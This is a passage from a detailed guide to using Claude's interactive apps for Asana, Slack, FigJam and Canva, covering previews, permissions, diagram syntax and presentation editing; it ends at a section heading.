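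The previews also did not cover the riskiest actions. VentureBeat reported that a human had to give approval before Claude could create or modify any work in Asana, but Asana provided no preview for changing an existing task, and it provides none now for deleting one. A mistaken deletion is more serious than a mistaken new task because it can also remove subtasks. For actions without a preview, the user depends on Claude's own approval settings.

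Asana has since built a more selective check into `update_project`. Claude must show what the change would do and get the user's explicit confirmation before adding members to a project, making it public or changing its default access, but not before renaming a section. That seems a much better use of the user's attention, because it interrupts them when a mistake could expose confidential work.

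Customers appear to want the freedom too, although the best figure comes from an interested party. In June 2026 Reworked reported Bose's statement that 93% of participants in an Asana early access programme let Asana's own AI agents create and update work without supervision. People who volunteer to try agents early are probably more relaxed about them than most. In Anthropic's *Q&A* about the same agents, Bose also argued that it is "backwards" to see collaboration as a constraint on autonomy, and that agents struggle when they lack context. Bose said something similar in January, when the remedy was a confirmation button.

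Asana is right to offer both kinds of tool, and it could have done so at launch. The remaining weakness is that Claude often chooses between them, so a user who wants to see a plan first should ask for that in the prompt, as in Asana's example, "Preview a project plan for our Q4 launch".

### Workspaces, plans and half-finished batches

An Asana workspace holds one organisation's projects and people. The user picks a workspace when connecting, and Claude can work only in that one for the session. Asana chose this because AI models had been wasting time looking up the workspace before each action, and because it wanted a security boundary. Most employees have only one workspace, so the limit won't affect them. But a programme director for two non-profit organisations, who deliberately kept their data apart, complained about having to choose one in Claude, and a developer at a software house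 had dozens of client workspaces.

The launch app works with every Asana plan, including the free one. According to Asana's help page, however, anyone who uses Claude with a team account needs an Asana administrator to approve the app for the whole organisation. Approval requires a feature called App Management, which the Starter plan lacks, so a small company that pays for both Starter and Claude may still have trouble connecting them. Asana's developer guide from February is stricter, limiting control over individual AI apps to the Enterprise+ and Legacy Enterprise plans. A company on a plan in between may need to check with Asana whether it can approve the app. Asana also limits advanced task search (`search_tasks`) to "Premium" accounts, an old plan name that probably stands for paid plans in general. On other plans, Claude can still list tasks, but with fewer filters.

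With direct tools, part of a batch can fail, a problem that one-at-a-time previews mostly avoided. Asana returns the tasks it created, the tasks that failed and a short summary. It warns developers to inspect the failures before retrying, because repeating the whole request would duplicate the tasks that succeeded. An update that Asana reports as failed may still have changed part of the task.

Soon after direct creation returned, a user reported in *mcp__asana__create_tasks persistent server error with Claude Code* that the first new task in a project worked and every later one failed. Asana's server returned "Created 0 of 1 tasks" and a nonsense phrase, "16 crazy dogs dive awfully clearly", which Asana's support staff can use to trace the error. The response also suggested trying again in 30 seconds, but the user had already been seeing the fault for about a day. Asana later fixed it, and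 another user confirmed the fix.

Whitehead's *Claude Integration* describes what is probably the same fault, in an attempt to build 13 projects with Claude Cowork. The first project went through review and came out perfectly. After that, Claude could create projects but not the tasks inside them, and waiting five hours and reconnecting didn't help. It therefore makes sense for anyone who asks for the product launch campaign without a preview to open it in Asana and check that all four sections have tasks before telling the team it is ready.

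## Slack: drafting, previewing and sending messages

Slack is a workplace messaging service where people talk in public or private channels, in threads of replies under a single message, and in direct messages. The launch app lets Claude search those conversations, draft a message based on them and show the draft in an editable preview called the message composer. A preview matters more here than in Asana because colleagues may read a mistaken message within seconds, while a user can often delete a mistaken task before anyone notices it.

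### From a thread to a posted update

Suppose a project manager's team spent the morning in a #website thread working out why a new website has to launch on 10 March instead of 3 March. The marketing team hasn't seen the thread, so the manager asks Claude, "Find today's thread in #website about the launch date and draft an update for #marketing."

Claude first has to find the thread. It can use `slack_search_public`, which covers only public channels, or `slack_search_public_and_private`, which adds private channels and direct messages. It then calls `slack_read_thread`, which returns the opening message and all the replies. These descriptions come from *Slack MCP server*, a catalogue page by Speakeasy, a company that sells software for controlling AI connections. Claude needs to read to the end of the thread because someone might propose 8 March in the first reply and the group might settle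 on 10 March in the last. If the user names the channel, Claude is less likely to pick up a similar discussion from last year.

Claude then writes the message, and the composer displays it as a card in the conversation. The draft might look like this:

> **Website launch moves to 10 March**
>
> The payment page failed its test on Monday, and the fix will take a week. Dana will retest the page on 6 March. Please hold the launch email until Dana confirms.

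The manager can edit the text while the preview updates, or ask Claude in the chat for a shorter version, before sending the message. Slack described the same sequence in its February 2026 feature announcement: search for context, draft, edit with a live preview, and review before sending.

The preview shows the message with Slack's formatting. Slack uses its own markup, mrkdwn, which puts one asterisk on each side of bold text. Claude normally writes Markdown, which uses two, so a message in the wrong markup can arrive with stray asterisks. Anthropic's public collection of plugins for Claude includes a guide to writing Slack messages, reproduced in Open Skill Index's *Slack Messaging Best Practices*.

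The manager should check the draft's content and destination as well as its formatting. If the team agreed on part of the plan by phone, the thread won't contain it and the draft will probably miss it. Claude might also repeat something from a private channel in a message to a public one. Slack's permissions don't prevent this, because the manager can read the private channel and post in the public one. Two channels can also have very similar names, so the message could be addressed to the wrong one.

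### Whose name the message carries

The update appears in #marketing under the manager's name. Claude acts through the token Slack issues when the manager signs in, and Slack's help guide says AI assistants take actions "on your behalf". Scalekit, another company that sells software for connecting AI agents, states explicitly that messages, reactions and document edits carry the name of the Slack user who authorised the agent.

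Slack's developer documentation sets out the permissions behind each step:

| Step | Tool | Permission on the user's token |
|---|---|---|
| Search public channels | `slack_search_public` | `search:read.public` |
| Search private channels and direct messages too | `slack_search_public_and_private` | The permission above, plus `search:read.private`, `search:read.mpim` (group messages) and `search:read.im` (direct messages) |
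| Read a thread | `slack_read_thread` | `channels:history` for public channels, `groups:history` for private ones |
| Post a message now | `slack_send_message` | `chat:write` |
| Post a message later | `slack_schedule_message` | `chat:write` |

The `chat:write` permission covers both sending and scheduling messages, so users can't allow only one of them on Slack's consent screen. To do that, they have to block the other tool in Claude's settings.

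The documentation doesn't cover whether colleagues see any sign that Claude helped with a message. Anyone who wants to check can send a test message to a willing colleague first.

### Drafting and sending are different tools

`slack_send_message` posts a message and returns a link to it. According to the description that Speakeasy reproduces, `slack_send_message_draft` saves the text without posting it, under "Drafts & Sent" in Slack, where the user can finish it.

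That doesn't quite match Slack's documentation, which describes drafting, formatting and previewing messages "directly within AI clients" such as Claude. A likely explanation is that the drafting tool opens the composer if the application can display it and otherwise saves a draft in Slack, but the documentation doesn't specify which tool opens the composer. If Claude says it has made a draft but no card appears, the draft is probably in "Drafts & Sent".

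Anthropic's *Slack*, the connector's directory page, lists 11 tools as of December 2026, including `slack_send_message` but none for drafting or scheduling. The list is probably incomplete rather than evidence that Claude can't preview messages, because it also lacks every tool that Slack added in May and September. The guide in Anthropic's plugin collection names both the sending tool and the drafting tool, and Anthropic's help page gives "a message draft ready to send" as an example of what an inline card can show.

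If a user types "Tell #marketing the launch has moved to 10 March", Claude can call `slack_send_message` and post the message without opening the composer. As with any direct tool, the only check is then Claude's approval prompt, which the user may have turned off. Claude may decide to show a draft first, but the tools don't require it to.

Anthropic's launch promise that users could "review before you post" is therefore true of drafts but not of every message. The safest arrangement is to explicitly ask for a draft and leave the sending tool on "Needs approval". Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts who switch off Slack's interface as a precaution could remove the preview while leaving Claude able to send messages.

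### What was new in January 2026

The Slack connector was almost four months old when the interactive apps launched. Anthropic's *Claude and Slack* (2025), published on 1 October, introduced it for Team and Enterprise customers as a way for Claude to search channels, direct messages and shared files. Anthropic suggested using it to prepare for meetings, gather status updates from several channels, help new employees catch up and turn discussions into documentation. The announcement mentioned drafting replies, but not posting them to Slack from Claude.

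On 26 January 2026 Anthropic launched the composer, a better way to write messages, and extended the connector to Pro and Max subscribers. Company customers already had the connector.

Slack's MCP server was still in limited release at the time. Slack made it generally available on 17 February 2026 and reported that searches and tool calls by AI agents had increased 25-fold since October. That increase is weak evidence of how much people used the composer, because it covers more than 50 partner companies and is measured from the limited release, when usage was presumably low.

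In August 2026, Anthropic's *Slack integration* still listed the connector as available only on Team and Enterprise plans, months after other subscribers had gained access. It also said users had to install Claude's app in Slack before using the connector. That step may be outdated too, since most of the page covers a version of the Slack app that Anthropic has replaced. If the connection fails, though, a missing app is one of the first causes to rule out.

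### What Slack has added since

Besides writing messages, Claude can work with canvases, which are formatted documents that people share inside Slack. Slack's server could create them by February 2026, and Claude can now read and update them too. In the website example, the manager could put the full revised schedule in a canvas and post only a short message with a link. Claude can't create canvases on Slack's free plan.

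The start date of scheduling is less clear. Speakeasy's catalogue includes `slack_schedule_message` but none of the tools Slack released in May, so scheduling probably came before them. Scheduling lets a user write an update late at night and have it posted at nine the next morning. Slack's documentation lists no tool for cancelling a scheduled message, or for editing or deleting one Claude has posted, so users will probably have to correct mistakes in Slack itself.

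On 13 May 2026 Slack added tools for reacting to messages with emoji, creating channels and group conversations, listing a channel's members and a workspace's custom emoji, and reading files. Reading files is probably the most useful for drafting. If someone had attached the failed test report to the #website thread, Claude could now use the report as well as the team's comments on it. Slack later added a tool for retrieving the reactions to a message, so the manager could ask Claude how people had reacted to the update.

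Claude next gained access to Slack Lists in September, according to Slack's release page. Lists are tables whose columns hold things like dates, people and statuses. The release page says AI assistants can create, read, update and delete lists and their records, but the developer documentation covers only creating, reading and updating. It's safer to assume that users still have to delete them in Slack.

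The September release also let AI assistants upload files and look up which channels a user belongs to. Uploading takes two steps. The second makes the file visible and can also share it in a channel with a message, which gives Claude another way to post. An owner who wants Claude to read Slack but never write to colleagues would therefore have to block uploading and scheduling as well as `slack_send_message`.

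Anthropic offers Cowork users a Slack plugin that adds ready-made instructions to the same connection. Its sample prompts include "Generate my standup update from yesterday's activity" (a standup is a short daily team meeting) and a request for a weekly digest of two channels. These tasks suit Claude well because the material is already in Slack and the user knows enough to spot errors, though a standup update will miss any work the user never mentioned there.

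### Administrators, rate limits and logs

On a company account, the Claude owner has to enable the connector, and a Slack administrator may also have to approve Claude as an app. Slack requires every AI application that uses its server to have a registered Slack app with a fixed identity. It accepts only apps from its public marketplace and apps a company has built for itself.

Slack associates each request with the app that made it, so the fixed identity probably also lets an administrator tell from the audit logs that a message came through Claude, even though it carries an employee's name.

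Slack limits how often Claude can use each tool. According to the documentation, Claude can search for channels or people at least 20 times a minute and read channels or threads at least 50 times a minute, with separate rules for searching and sending messages. An update based on one thread takes only a few calls, but a digest of a hundred channels could reach the limit, and Claude would then have to wait or work from only some of the channels.

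The connector belongs to the user's Claude account, not to a particular workspace, so a consultant who uses several clients' workspaces might ask about one client while Claude is connected to another's Slack. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Slack* suggests disconnecting and reconnecting when changing workspaces, or keeping a separate Claude account for each. Both are clumsy, but separate accounts are probably worth the trouble for confidential client work.

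### Mentioning @Claude inside Slack

The launch app is easy to confuse with a different product, in which people type "@Claude" in a Slack channel to bring Claude into it. Anthropic announced both in the same post in October 2025.

The original version of @Claude linked to each person's own Claude account and used that person's connectors. It could read the latest 20 messages in a channel and the latest 50 in a thread. Anthropic announced that it would draft replies privately for the user to review. According to Anthropic's help page, however, Claude replies directly in the thread, where everyone with access can see the answer, and users can delete a reply they didn't mean to share.

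Anthropic has since replaced that version with Claude Tag, which it announced on 23 June (*Introducing Claude Tag*, 2026). Slack gave 3 August as the date of the change. Claude now takes part in channels as a separate member of the team, and anyone in the channel can add to a request or redirect it. If a company turns on what Anthropic calls "ambient" behaviour, Claude can also post updates and follow up on unfinished threads without being asked.

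| | Slack connector in Claude | Claude Tag in Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user types the request | In Claude | In Slack |
| Name on a message in a channel | The user's | Claude's |
| What Claude can reach | Whatever the user can open in Slack, within the permissions granted | Whatever an administrator has allowed for that channel |
| Who can follow the work | The user | Everyone in the channel |
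| Claude plans | All | Team and Enterprise, in beta |

When someone sends @Claude a direct message, Claude still works through that person's account, according to Anthropic's migration guide. In a channel, Claude can also use the personal connectors of whoever made the request, but it has to ask that person first.

The connector is better for the website update if marketing should hear it from the project manager. Claude Tag would be more useful for watching the #website channel afterwards and reminding the team if nobody has reported on the retest by 6 March.

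## Figma: turning text into FigJam flowcharts and Gantt charts

FigJam is a shared whiteboard from the design service Figma, where a team can put up sticky notes, sketch ideas and edit diagrams together. With the launch app, a user describes a process or schedule to Claude and gets back a FigJam diagram that the team can rearrange.

### From a document to a board

Users can start a diagram from a written prompt, a PDF, an image or a screenshot, according to Nicastro in *Figma Integrates Anthropic’s Claude to Generate Diagrams Inside FigJam*. UIUXShowcase's *From AI Conversations to Visual Thinking*, which reads much like Figma's own marketing, suggested that product managers could make an early Gantt chart from a requirements document, and that engineers could map a system's services and data flows from its documentation or code.

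The tool that makes the diagram, `generate_diagram`, accepts only text, so Claude has to read the PDF or image, work out the steps and how they connect, and write them in Mermaid, a simple language for describing diagrams. Figma's server turns the Mermaid text into shapes and arrows on a FigJam board. Mermaid describes what connects to what and leaves most of the layout to the drawing software, so a diagram made from a photo of a whiteboard sketch has everything in new positions. If Claude misreads someone's handwriting, the mistake appears on the board.

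Figma publishes its instructions for AI agents using this tool on GitHub, in the `mcp-server-guide` repository. Tessl's *figma-generate-diagram*, an entry in an online registry of such instructions, reproduces them and lists its copy as in sync with Figma's since 10 May 2026. Each call needs a title and the Mermaid text. Claude can also send a short sentence about what the user is trying to accomplish, which Figma uses partly to track how people use its products. When someone diagrams a confidential plan, this sentence may go to Figma along with the diagram.

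Figma then returns an interface or a link. Claude shows the diagram in the conversation, and the user opens it in FigJam to edit it. Nicastro described teams refining these diagrams in shared workspaces, but according to Figma's instructions, a new diagram goes into a new file in the user's drafts, so the user will probably have to share the file before colleagues can work on it.

`generate_diagram` is a direct tool, but it is much less risky than sending a Slack message directly, since an unwanted file in someone's drafts bothers nobody else. The lack of a preview matters more if Claude adds the diagram to a board the team already uses. PromptArmor (2025) lists the Figma connector's permissions as "Read", although this tool creates diagrams. If Claude's settings also classify it as read-only, blocking Figma's write tools wouldn't stop it, so an owner who wants to prevent new diagrams should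 block `generate_diagram` by name.

When source material is thin, Figma also instructs agents to ask one or two focused questions, such as "Who owns each step?", and to leave a gap rather than invent a connection. Agents have to load these instructions separately from the tool, so Claude may not have them in an ordinary chat. A user can get much the same effect by adding "leave out anything the document doesn't specify, and list the gaps" to the request.

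### A flowchart with one decision

Suppose the project manager from the Slack example wants to show the marketing team why the launch email has to wait. The manager asks Claude, "Make a FigJam flowchart of the payment page retest. If it passes, we send the launch email. If it fails, we fix the page and test again." Claude might write this:

```
flowchart LR
    retest[Retest payment page] --> passed{"Did it pass?"}
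    passed -->|Yes| email[Send launch email]
    passed -->|No| fix[Fix payment page]
    fix --> retest
```

The first line makes the diagram a flowchart that runs from left to right (`LR`). Replacing `LR` with `TD` would make it run from top to bottom.

The second line creates two shapes and joins them with an arrow, `-->`. The words `retest` and `passed` are short names for referring to the shapes elsewhere in the text, and the words in brackets are the labels shown on the board. Square brackets make a rectangle, and curly brackets make a diamond, the usual shape for a decision. The quotation marks are there because Figma requires them around any label with special characters.

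The third and fourth lines create the boxes for the email and the fix and draw the arrows to them from the diamond. Each arrow's label is written between upright bars. The last line draws an arrow from the fix back to the retest, so the process repeats until the page passes.

Users don't need to learn Mermaid syntax, but they can ask Claude to show the Mermaid text before creating the board and check that every decision has both a "yes" and a "no" branch. A missing branch is easier to spot in five lines of text than in a large diagram.

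It also helps when a diagram fails for no obvious reason. Mermaid's *Flowcharts* warns that the lowercase word "end" breaks a flowchart, an easy mistake to make in the last box of a process. Capitalising any of its letters fixes the problem. Figma's tool also rejects emojis anywhere in the text, so a user who pastes in a document containing them may need to ask Claude to take them out.

### A Gantt chart of four tasks

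For the schedule, the manager asks for a Gantt chart with four tasks. Claude might write:

```
gantt
    title Website launch
    dateFormat YYYY-MM-DD
    section Payment page
        Fix payment page    :fix, 2026-03-02, 4d
        Retest payment page :retest, after fix, 1d
    section Launch
        Write launch email  :email, 2026-03-04, 2d
        Launch website      :launch, 2026-03-10, 1d
```

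The first three lines set the type of diagram, its title and the order of year, month and day in the dates. Each `section` line starts a group with its own heading. The other four lines are tasks, with the visible name before the colon and the scheduling details after it:

| Task | How to read the details | Resulting bar |
|---|---|---|
| Fix payment page | Short name `fix`, starts on 2 March, lasts four days | 2 to 5 March |
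| Retest payment page | Short name `retest`, starts when `fix` finishes, lasts one day | 6 March |
| Write launch email | Short name `email`, starts on 4 March, lasts two days | 4 to 5 March |
| Launch website | Short name `launch`, starts on 10 March, lasts one day | 10 March |

The only dependency is `after fix`. If the fix takes eight days instead of four, and Claude changes `4d` to `8d`, the retest moves to 10 March automatically. The launch stays on 10 March because nothing links it to the retest, so the chart would show, with no warning, the website launching on the same day as the test it is supposed to wait for.

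Linking the launch to the retest would schedule it too early. In Mermaid, `after retest` means "start as soon as the retest finishes", which in the original plan is Saturday 7 March. Mermaid's *Gantt diagrams* includes an instruction, `excludes weekends`, that leaves Saturdays and Sundays out of the calculation. With it, the launch would fall on Monday 9 March, still a day earlier than the team wants. It's probably best to keep the fixed launch date and ask Claude to check it against the retest whenever the plan changes.

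Weekends also affect task length. A four-day task that starts on a Thursday ends on Sunday by default, but on the following Tuesday if the chart excludes weekends. A manager who plans in working days should say so in the prompt, then check a few bars against a calendar, since Figma doesn't draw everything Mermaid can express.

### What the Gantt chart loses

The clearest example is colour. Mermaid lets users style a chart and mark each task as `done`, `active` or `crit` (critical). Figma's server removes styling from Gantt charts before drawing them, and according to Tessl's copy of the instructions, the finished chart has no colours. The three status marks probably have no visible effect either, because in Mermaid they mainly change how a bar looks.

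This is a loss for project managers, because many people read a Gantt chart by colour, with one colour for each team or red for late tasks. In the FigJam version, a finished task looks the same as one that nobody has started.

There are a few ways around it. Claude can put each team's tasks in a separate section, or write the status into the task's name, as in "DONE Fix payment page". The manager can also colour the bars by hand in FigJam, preferably once the dates are settled, because a new version of the chart won't include the manual changes. Figma suggests having the agent add the colours with a second tool, `use_figma`, but that tool may not be available in the Claude chat.

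Dependencies are also harder to see than UIUXShowcase implied when it claimed that early Gantt charts help product managers spot dependencies and risks sooner. In Mermaid, `after` only sets a start date, and the syntax has no arrow to join two bars. Someone looking at the website chart can see that the retest comes after the fix, but not whether it has to. A flowchart shows that better, so a manager with a complicated plan may want both. Writing the chart may be more useful than the chart itself, since Claude has to decide which tasks depend on others and the manager can ask it to explain those choices.

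The chart also shows a schedule without managing it. If someone drags the fix to a later date in FigJam, the retest probably stays where it was, because Figma used `after fix` only to place the retest when it drew the chart. The chart doesn't assign tasks to people either, which Asana can do. FigJam suits the first conversation about a plan, when many of the dates are guesses and people want to move things around. Once the team has agreed on the dates, a service that tracks them is a better fit.

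### Supported and unsupported diagrams

Anthropic's launch promise of "other visual diagrams in FigJam" sounds like almost anything, but the tool supports five types:

| Type | What it shows | Example request |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | Steps, decisions and the paths between them | "Show how we approve a refund" |
| Sequence diagram | Messages between people or systems, in order | "Show what happens between the browser, our site and the bank when someone pays" |
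| State diagram | The conditions something can be in and what moves it from one to another | "Show how an order goes from placed to paid, shipped or cancelled" |
| Gantt chart | Tasks along a calendar | "Show the launch plan for March" |
| Entity-relationship diagram | The tables in a database and how they connect | "Show how customers, orders and products relate" |

In Figma's instructions, flowcharts include decision trees, user journeys and software architecture maps, which show the services, databases and other parts of a system. Architecture maps have their own layout setting.

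The instructions also list ten types the tool can't make: pie charts, mind maps, Venn diagrams, class diagrams, journeys, timelines, quadrant charts, C4 diagrams, Git graphs and requirement diagrams. Several of these are specialist formats for software teams, so most office users won't miss them. Mind maps are the most surprising omission, since people often draw them on whiteboards.

"Journey" and "timeline" on the list are the names of particular Mermaid formats, and a user who asks for either one in plain English can still get something close. Claude can draw a customer's journey as a flowchart and a timeline as a Gantt chart. A flowchart that branches out from one central box would also make a passable mind map.

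Figma tells agents to explain that a diagram type is unsupported instead of trying to create it. But it drops some smaller details without an error message, such as notes that Claude has attached to the participants in a sequence diagram. A user who asked for notes may want to check for them and add any missing ones as sticky notes.

Claude's built-in visuals are an alternative to FigJam for pie charts. Anthropic has stressed that these visuals are temporary, and they can change or disappear as the conversation goes on. A FigJam board stays in the user's Figma account, so it is better for anything the team will need later.

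### Changing a diagram after Claude makes it

The manager asks Claude to add a step in which Dana confirms the result. `generate_diagram` can't edit a finished flowchart, even to move a shape or change the fonts, so Claude has to rewrite the Mermaid text with the extra step and generate a new diagram.

By default, that new diagram also goes into a new file, so someone who asks for four versions ends up with four files in their drafts, three of them out of date. If the manager has already shared the first link, colleagues could keep looking at the old version while the manager and Claude work on another.

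Claude can avoid this by giving the tool the existing board's file key, a code in the board's web address. Figma then adds the new diagram to the same board, alongside the old one, which stays until somebody deletes it. Figma recommends asking the user which arrangement they prefer. In the Claude chat, it's safest to state the preference in the prompt, such as "add the new version to the same board", and to paste in the board's link if Claude seems to have lost track of it.

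Regenerating also discards manual edits because the new diagram starts from Claude's text. If the marketing team has spent an hour moving boxes and rewording labels, the new version won't include those changes unless Claude first reads the board or the user describes them. It therefore makes sense to settle the content with Claude before doing the layout in FigJam. Figma similarly advises that regenerating is usually faster for content changes, and that users should open the board to change fonts and positions. After two unsatisfactory attempts, the agent should stop and ask what is wrong.

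Some of these rules may not have applied in January. Tessl lists its copy of Figma's instructions as matching the original only since May, so users may not have been able to reuse a board at launch.

### What Figma added in April 2026

At launch, Figma's app in Claude mainly made new diagrams. In late April, Figma released tools and instructions that let AI agents work on FigJam boards more generally. Fla's *FigJam adds agent-driven planning and new MCP diagramming tools* describes agents reading and writing boards alongside human engineers, and better layouts for complex architecture and database diagrams.

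An agent edits the board through `use_figma`, which can also restore colours to a Gantt chart. Vibe Index's *figma-use-figjam* (2026) dates the tool's FigJam instructions to 28 April. They cover creating and modifying items on a board, and the copy on SkillsMP mentions changing the text of sticky notes, shapes, table cells and connectors. With this tool, an agent could add Dana's confirmation step without redrawing the chart, or attach a note to one box explaining why the first test failed.

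The release also included `generate-project-plan`, a set of written instructions that an agent follows while using the other tools. According to the website thehuman2ai, it turns a specification, a codebase or a conversation into a board with a project plan, a map of milestones or material for new team members. Tessl's *generate-project-plan* describes a board that can hold much more than a single Gantt chart, including sections for dependencies and milestones, columns of sticky notes for risks and open questions, and two to four options side by side for each design decision, with diagrams down the right.

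It's not certain how much of this works in an ordinary Claude conversation. The evidence points to the following:

| Job | What it needs | In the Claude chat |
|---|---|---|
| Create a diagram | `generate_diagram` | Yes |
| Read an existing board | `get_figjam` | Yes, according to Anthropic's directory |
| Edit notes, shapes and colours on a board | `use_figma` | Probably not; it works in Claude Code |
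| Build a full planning board | `use_figma` and the project plan instructions | Probably not; it works in Claude Code |

Anthropic's *Figma*, the connector's directory page, lists nine tools, including `generate_diagram` and `get_figjam` but not `use_figma`. The list probably isn't reliable enough to settle the question. PromptArmor lists the same nine tools and says the connector works with both Claude and Claude Code, yet Claude Code could write to boards in April. Either the list is out of date or it leaves out tools that only some products get. Anthropic's directory has had similar gaps for Asana and Slack.

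The better evidence is thehuman2ai's list of compatible products, which names seven coding tools, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI, but not the Claude chat. The list dates from April, though, and Figma has since widened access. Releasebot's *Figma Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, records 20 new partners for Figma's MCP server in October, including Dia, a web browser, and Meta Muse, which Figma presented as a tool for small business owners. The server is therefore no longer only for programmers. The October release also let agents edit Figma's new specification documents and create images. The quickest way to check whether the Claude chat has access is to look for `use_figma` among the Figma tools in Claude's connector settings. If it isn't there, users can still work on a board through Claude Code or make the changes by hand.

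Most of the other tools on Anthropic's page help developers turn Figma designs into code, for example by looking up the colours and spacing that a company uses across its products. One of them, `get_screenshot`, returns only a written description of the picture in Claude and Claude Code, so Claude may not notice that two labels in a diagram overlap or that an arrow crosses half the board. The user has to check for these problems in FigJam.

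Claude's ability to read FigJam boards may be the most useful addition for people who don't write code. After the marketing team rearranges the launch flowchart and adds sticky notes to it, the manager can give Claude the link and ask what has changed since the first version or which questions are still unanswered. Claude can then use the team's corrections in the next diagram or turn the agreed steps into Asana tasks.

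## Canva: outlining and designing presentations

Canva is an online design service where people without design training make presentations, posters and social media posts, often by adapting a template. Anthropic promised that users of the launch app could outline a presentation and then "customize branding and design in real-time to produce client-ready decks". The app can produce a first draft in a company's own colours. Changing that draft from the chat is harder, and two reviewers who work in design still did part of the work in Canva itself.

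### What was new in January 2026

Claude's Canva connector launched in July 2025, six months before the interactive apps. It let paying users create presentations, edit visuals and look through templates by typing requests, according to Digital Watch's *Claude integrates Canva to power AI-first workflows*. By December, Anthropic had published a walkthrough in which Claude turned a blog post into several infographics for the user to choose from. The user had to type in codes such as `#2D5A4A` to get a company's colours, and Anthropic recommended making small changes in Canva itself.

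In January 2026, Canva let Claude apply a company's Brand Kit (the colours, fonts and logos it stores in Canva) from the first draft. TechDefused's *Canva adds on-brand design generation inside Claude* reported that Claude was the first AI assistant to get this. ChatGPT followed about a week later. Canva's press release for ChatGPT also advertised a "Guided Presentation Builder", in which the user settles the story with the assistant before seeing any slides. The new parts were therefore the branding, the outline stage and the interface in the chat.

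### From a request to an outline

Suppose a small web agency wants to build a museum's new website. The agency's owner asks Claude, "Make a ten-slide proposal in Canva for the City Museum's new website, using our brand kit. Show me the outline first." These are the steps that follow:

| Step | Tool | What the owner sees | Saved in Canva? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the outline | None | Text in the chat | No |
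| Pick a brand kit | `list-brand-kits` | A choice of kits, if there are several | No |
| Generate designs | `generate-design` | Several designs to choose from | No |
| Choose one | `create-design-from-candidate` | A link to the editable deck | Yes |
| Change the deck | `edit_design` | Pictures of the changed slides | Only after a separate save |
| Export | `export-design` | A download link | The deck stays as it was |

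It helps to include "in Canva" in the request, because Claude has other ways to make slides and Canva warns developers that a vague design request may go to another service. Canva instructs AI assistants to make no more than five slides unless the user asks for more. Each extra slide adds to the wait, and 15 slides can take three times as long as five. These instructions appear in Canva's tool descriptions, which Composio's *How to connect Canva MCP with ChatGPT Work* reproduced in August 2026.

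The same descriptions tell Claude what to write before it generates anything. It needs a brief with the main messages and tone, a paragraph on how the story develops, and a plan for every slide. The plan for one slide might look like this:

> **Slide 4: Visitors struggle to buy tickets on their phones**
>
> **Goal:** Show why the museum needs a new website.
>
> **Bullets:** The ticket page is four taps from the home page. The booking form is too wide for a phone. Visitors can't save a half-finished booking.
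>
> **Visual:** Bar chart of completed bookings on phones and computers, 2025.
>
> **Speaker notes:** Start with the story of the school group that gave up on the form and called.
>
> **Transition:** The next slide shows how we would fix the form.

The bar chart needs numbers, and the owner hasn't supplied any. Canva tells Claude to suggest realistic figures labeled "example values" rather than leave blanks. This is risky in a client proposal, because the museum knows its own booking figures and the label could easily get lost in the design. Figma tells agents to leave a gap, which is safer here. The owner can ask Claude to do the same, or give it the real figures.

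Claude may create the designs without waiting for the user to approve the outline. Under Canva's published instructions for branded presentations, Claude goes straight from the outline to the designs and fills out a thin outline with "reasonable content". Asking to see the outline first is worthwhile because a mistake in the story is quicker to fix in text than across ten finished slides.

If the owner later asks for a new set of designs, Claude has to send the whole brief again, because `generate-design` has no record of earlier requests. If the new designs lack something the first set had, a likely reason is that Claude left it out of the second brief.

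### Choosing a design

If the agency has one brand kit, Claude uses it automatically. If it has several, Claude should ask which one to use, but an agency that also keeps its clients' kits in Canva would do better to name its own kit in the request.

Canva then generates candidates, each with a thumbnail. Only this step clearly has its own interface, since the tool descriptions mention a tool that only updates the candidate display. The owner replies with something like "Use the second option", and Canva turns that candidate into an editable presentation in the owner's account. Canva's list of common mistakes by AI assistants includes choosing a candidate for the user.

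As with a preview tool, the owner can reject every candidate before a deck reaches the account, but here the owner can't edit a candidate before choosing it. If the second option has the best layout but the wrong cover photo, the owner has to choose it and then replace the photo.

### Changing the deck

The owner now asks Claude to lower the price on slide 9 and replace the cover photo. Claude opens an editing session, receives the deck's text and images from Canva, and makes both changes in a draft. The deck changes only when Claude saves the draft. If the save fails, all the changes in that session are lost. Editing the deck in a browser at the same time can disrupt the session.

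Canva's instructions on confirmation are inconsistent. The saving tool's description tells Claude to show what has changed and wait for the user's explicit approval, while the editing tool's description tells it to show a preview and then save unless the user asks to cancel. Anthropic's *Canva*, the page for a plugin that adds ready-made instructions to the connector, says that all edits go through "a preview-and-approve flow". But users get the chance to approve edits only if Claude follows these instructions, and nothing in the documentation suggests that Canva blocks a save the user hasn't approved.

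Claude's approval settings now give users less control over saving Canva edits than they did. By October 2026, Canva had combined nine of its tools in Claude into two, `read_design` and `edit_design`. Saving used to have its own tool, so a user could let Claude draft freely and still require approval for each save. `edit_design` handles drafting and saving, so one approval setting covers both. It's best to ask Claude to show every changed slide before saving, because the preview includes only the first by default. For an important deck, Claude can also make a copy and edit that.

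Some changes still require Canva's own editor:

| Part of the deck | What Claude can do | What to do in Canva |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Add or rewrite it, and change its colour, size, weight and alignment | Change to a different font |
| Images | Add, replace, move, resize or delete them | Put a picture in an empty frame |
| Layout | Move and resize text and images | Draw shapes, group elements or bring one in front of another |
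| Slides | Add a slide, reuse slides from an older deck or merge two decks | Add animations |

The font limit comes from Canva's descriptions. The other limits in the last column come mostly from a March 2026 test in which Claude explained what it couldn't do. Claude was wrong about its abilities several times in that test, but Canva's August descriptions also list no operations for shapes, layers, groups or animation. Canva later let Claude add new text and slides, so it may remove other limits too.

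The promise of customising a deck "in real-time" was therefore somewhat overstated. The deck's owner has to request each change and wait for a new picture, and can't switch fonts from the chat. Canva's February press release mentioned a live preview only for ChatGPT. Anthropic's November upgrade may have brought Claude closer to real-time editing, since KIberblick's headline about it translates as "Claude now works directly in Asana and Canva".

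### Exporting and opening in Canva

Once the deck is ready, Claude checks which formats Canva supports for it and returns a download link. The owner could get a PDF to send to the museum or a PowerPoint file for a client who wants to edit it. The link expires, so it's better to email the file than the link.

Canva's *Design edit handoff* tells developers not to stop at the export, because the user then has a file they can't edit. Claude should also give the owner a link that opens the deck in Canva. Exporting from there is often more convenient. In the March test, the files Claude exported had long strings of numbers for names, whereas Canva's own download normally uses the design's title.

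### Brand kits, autofill and Canva plans

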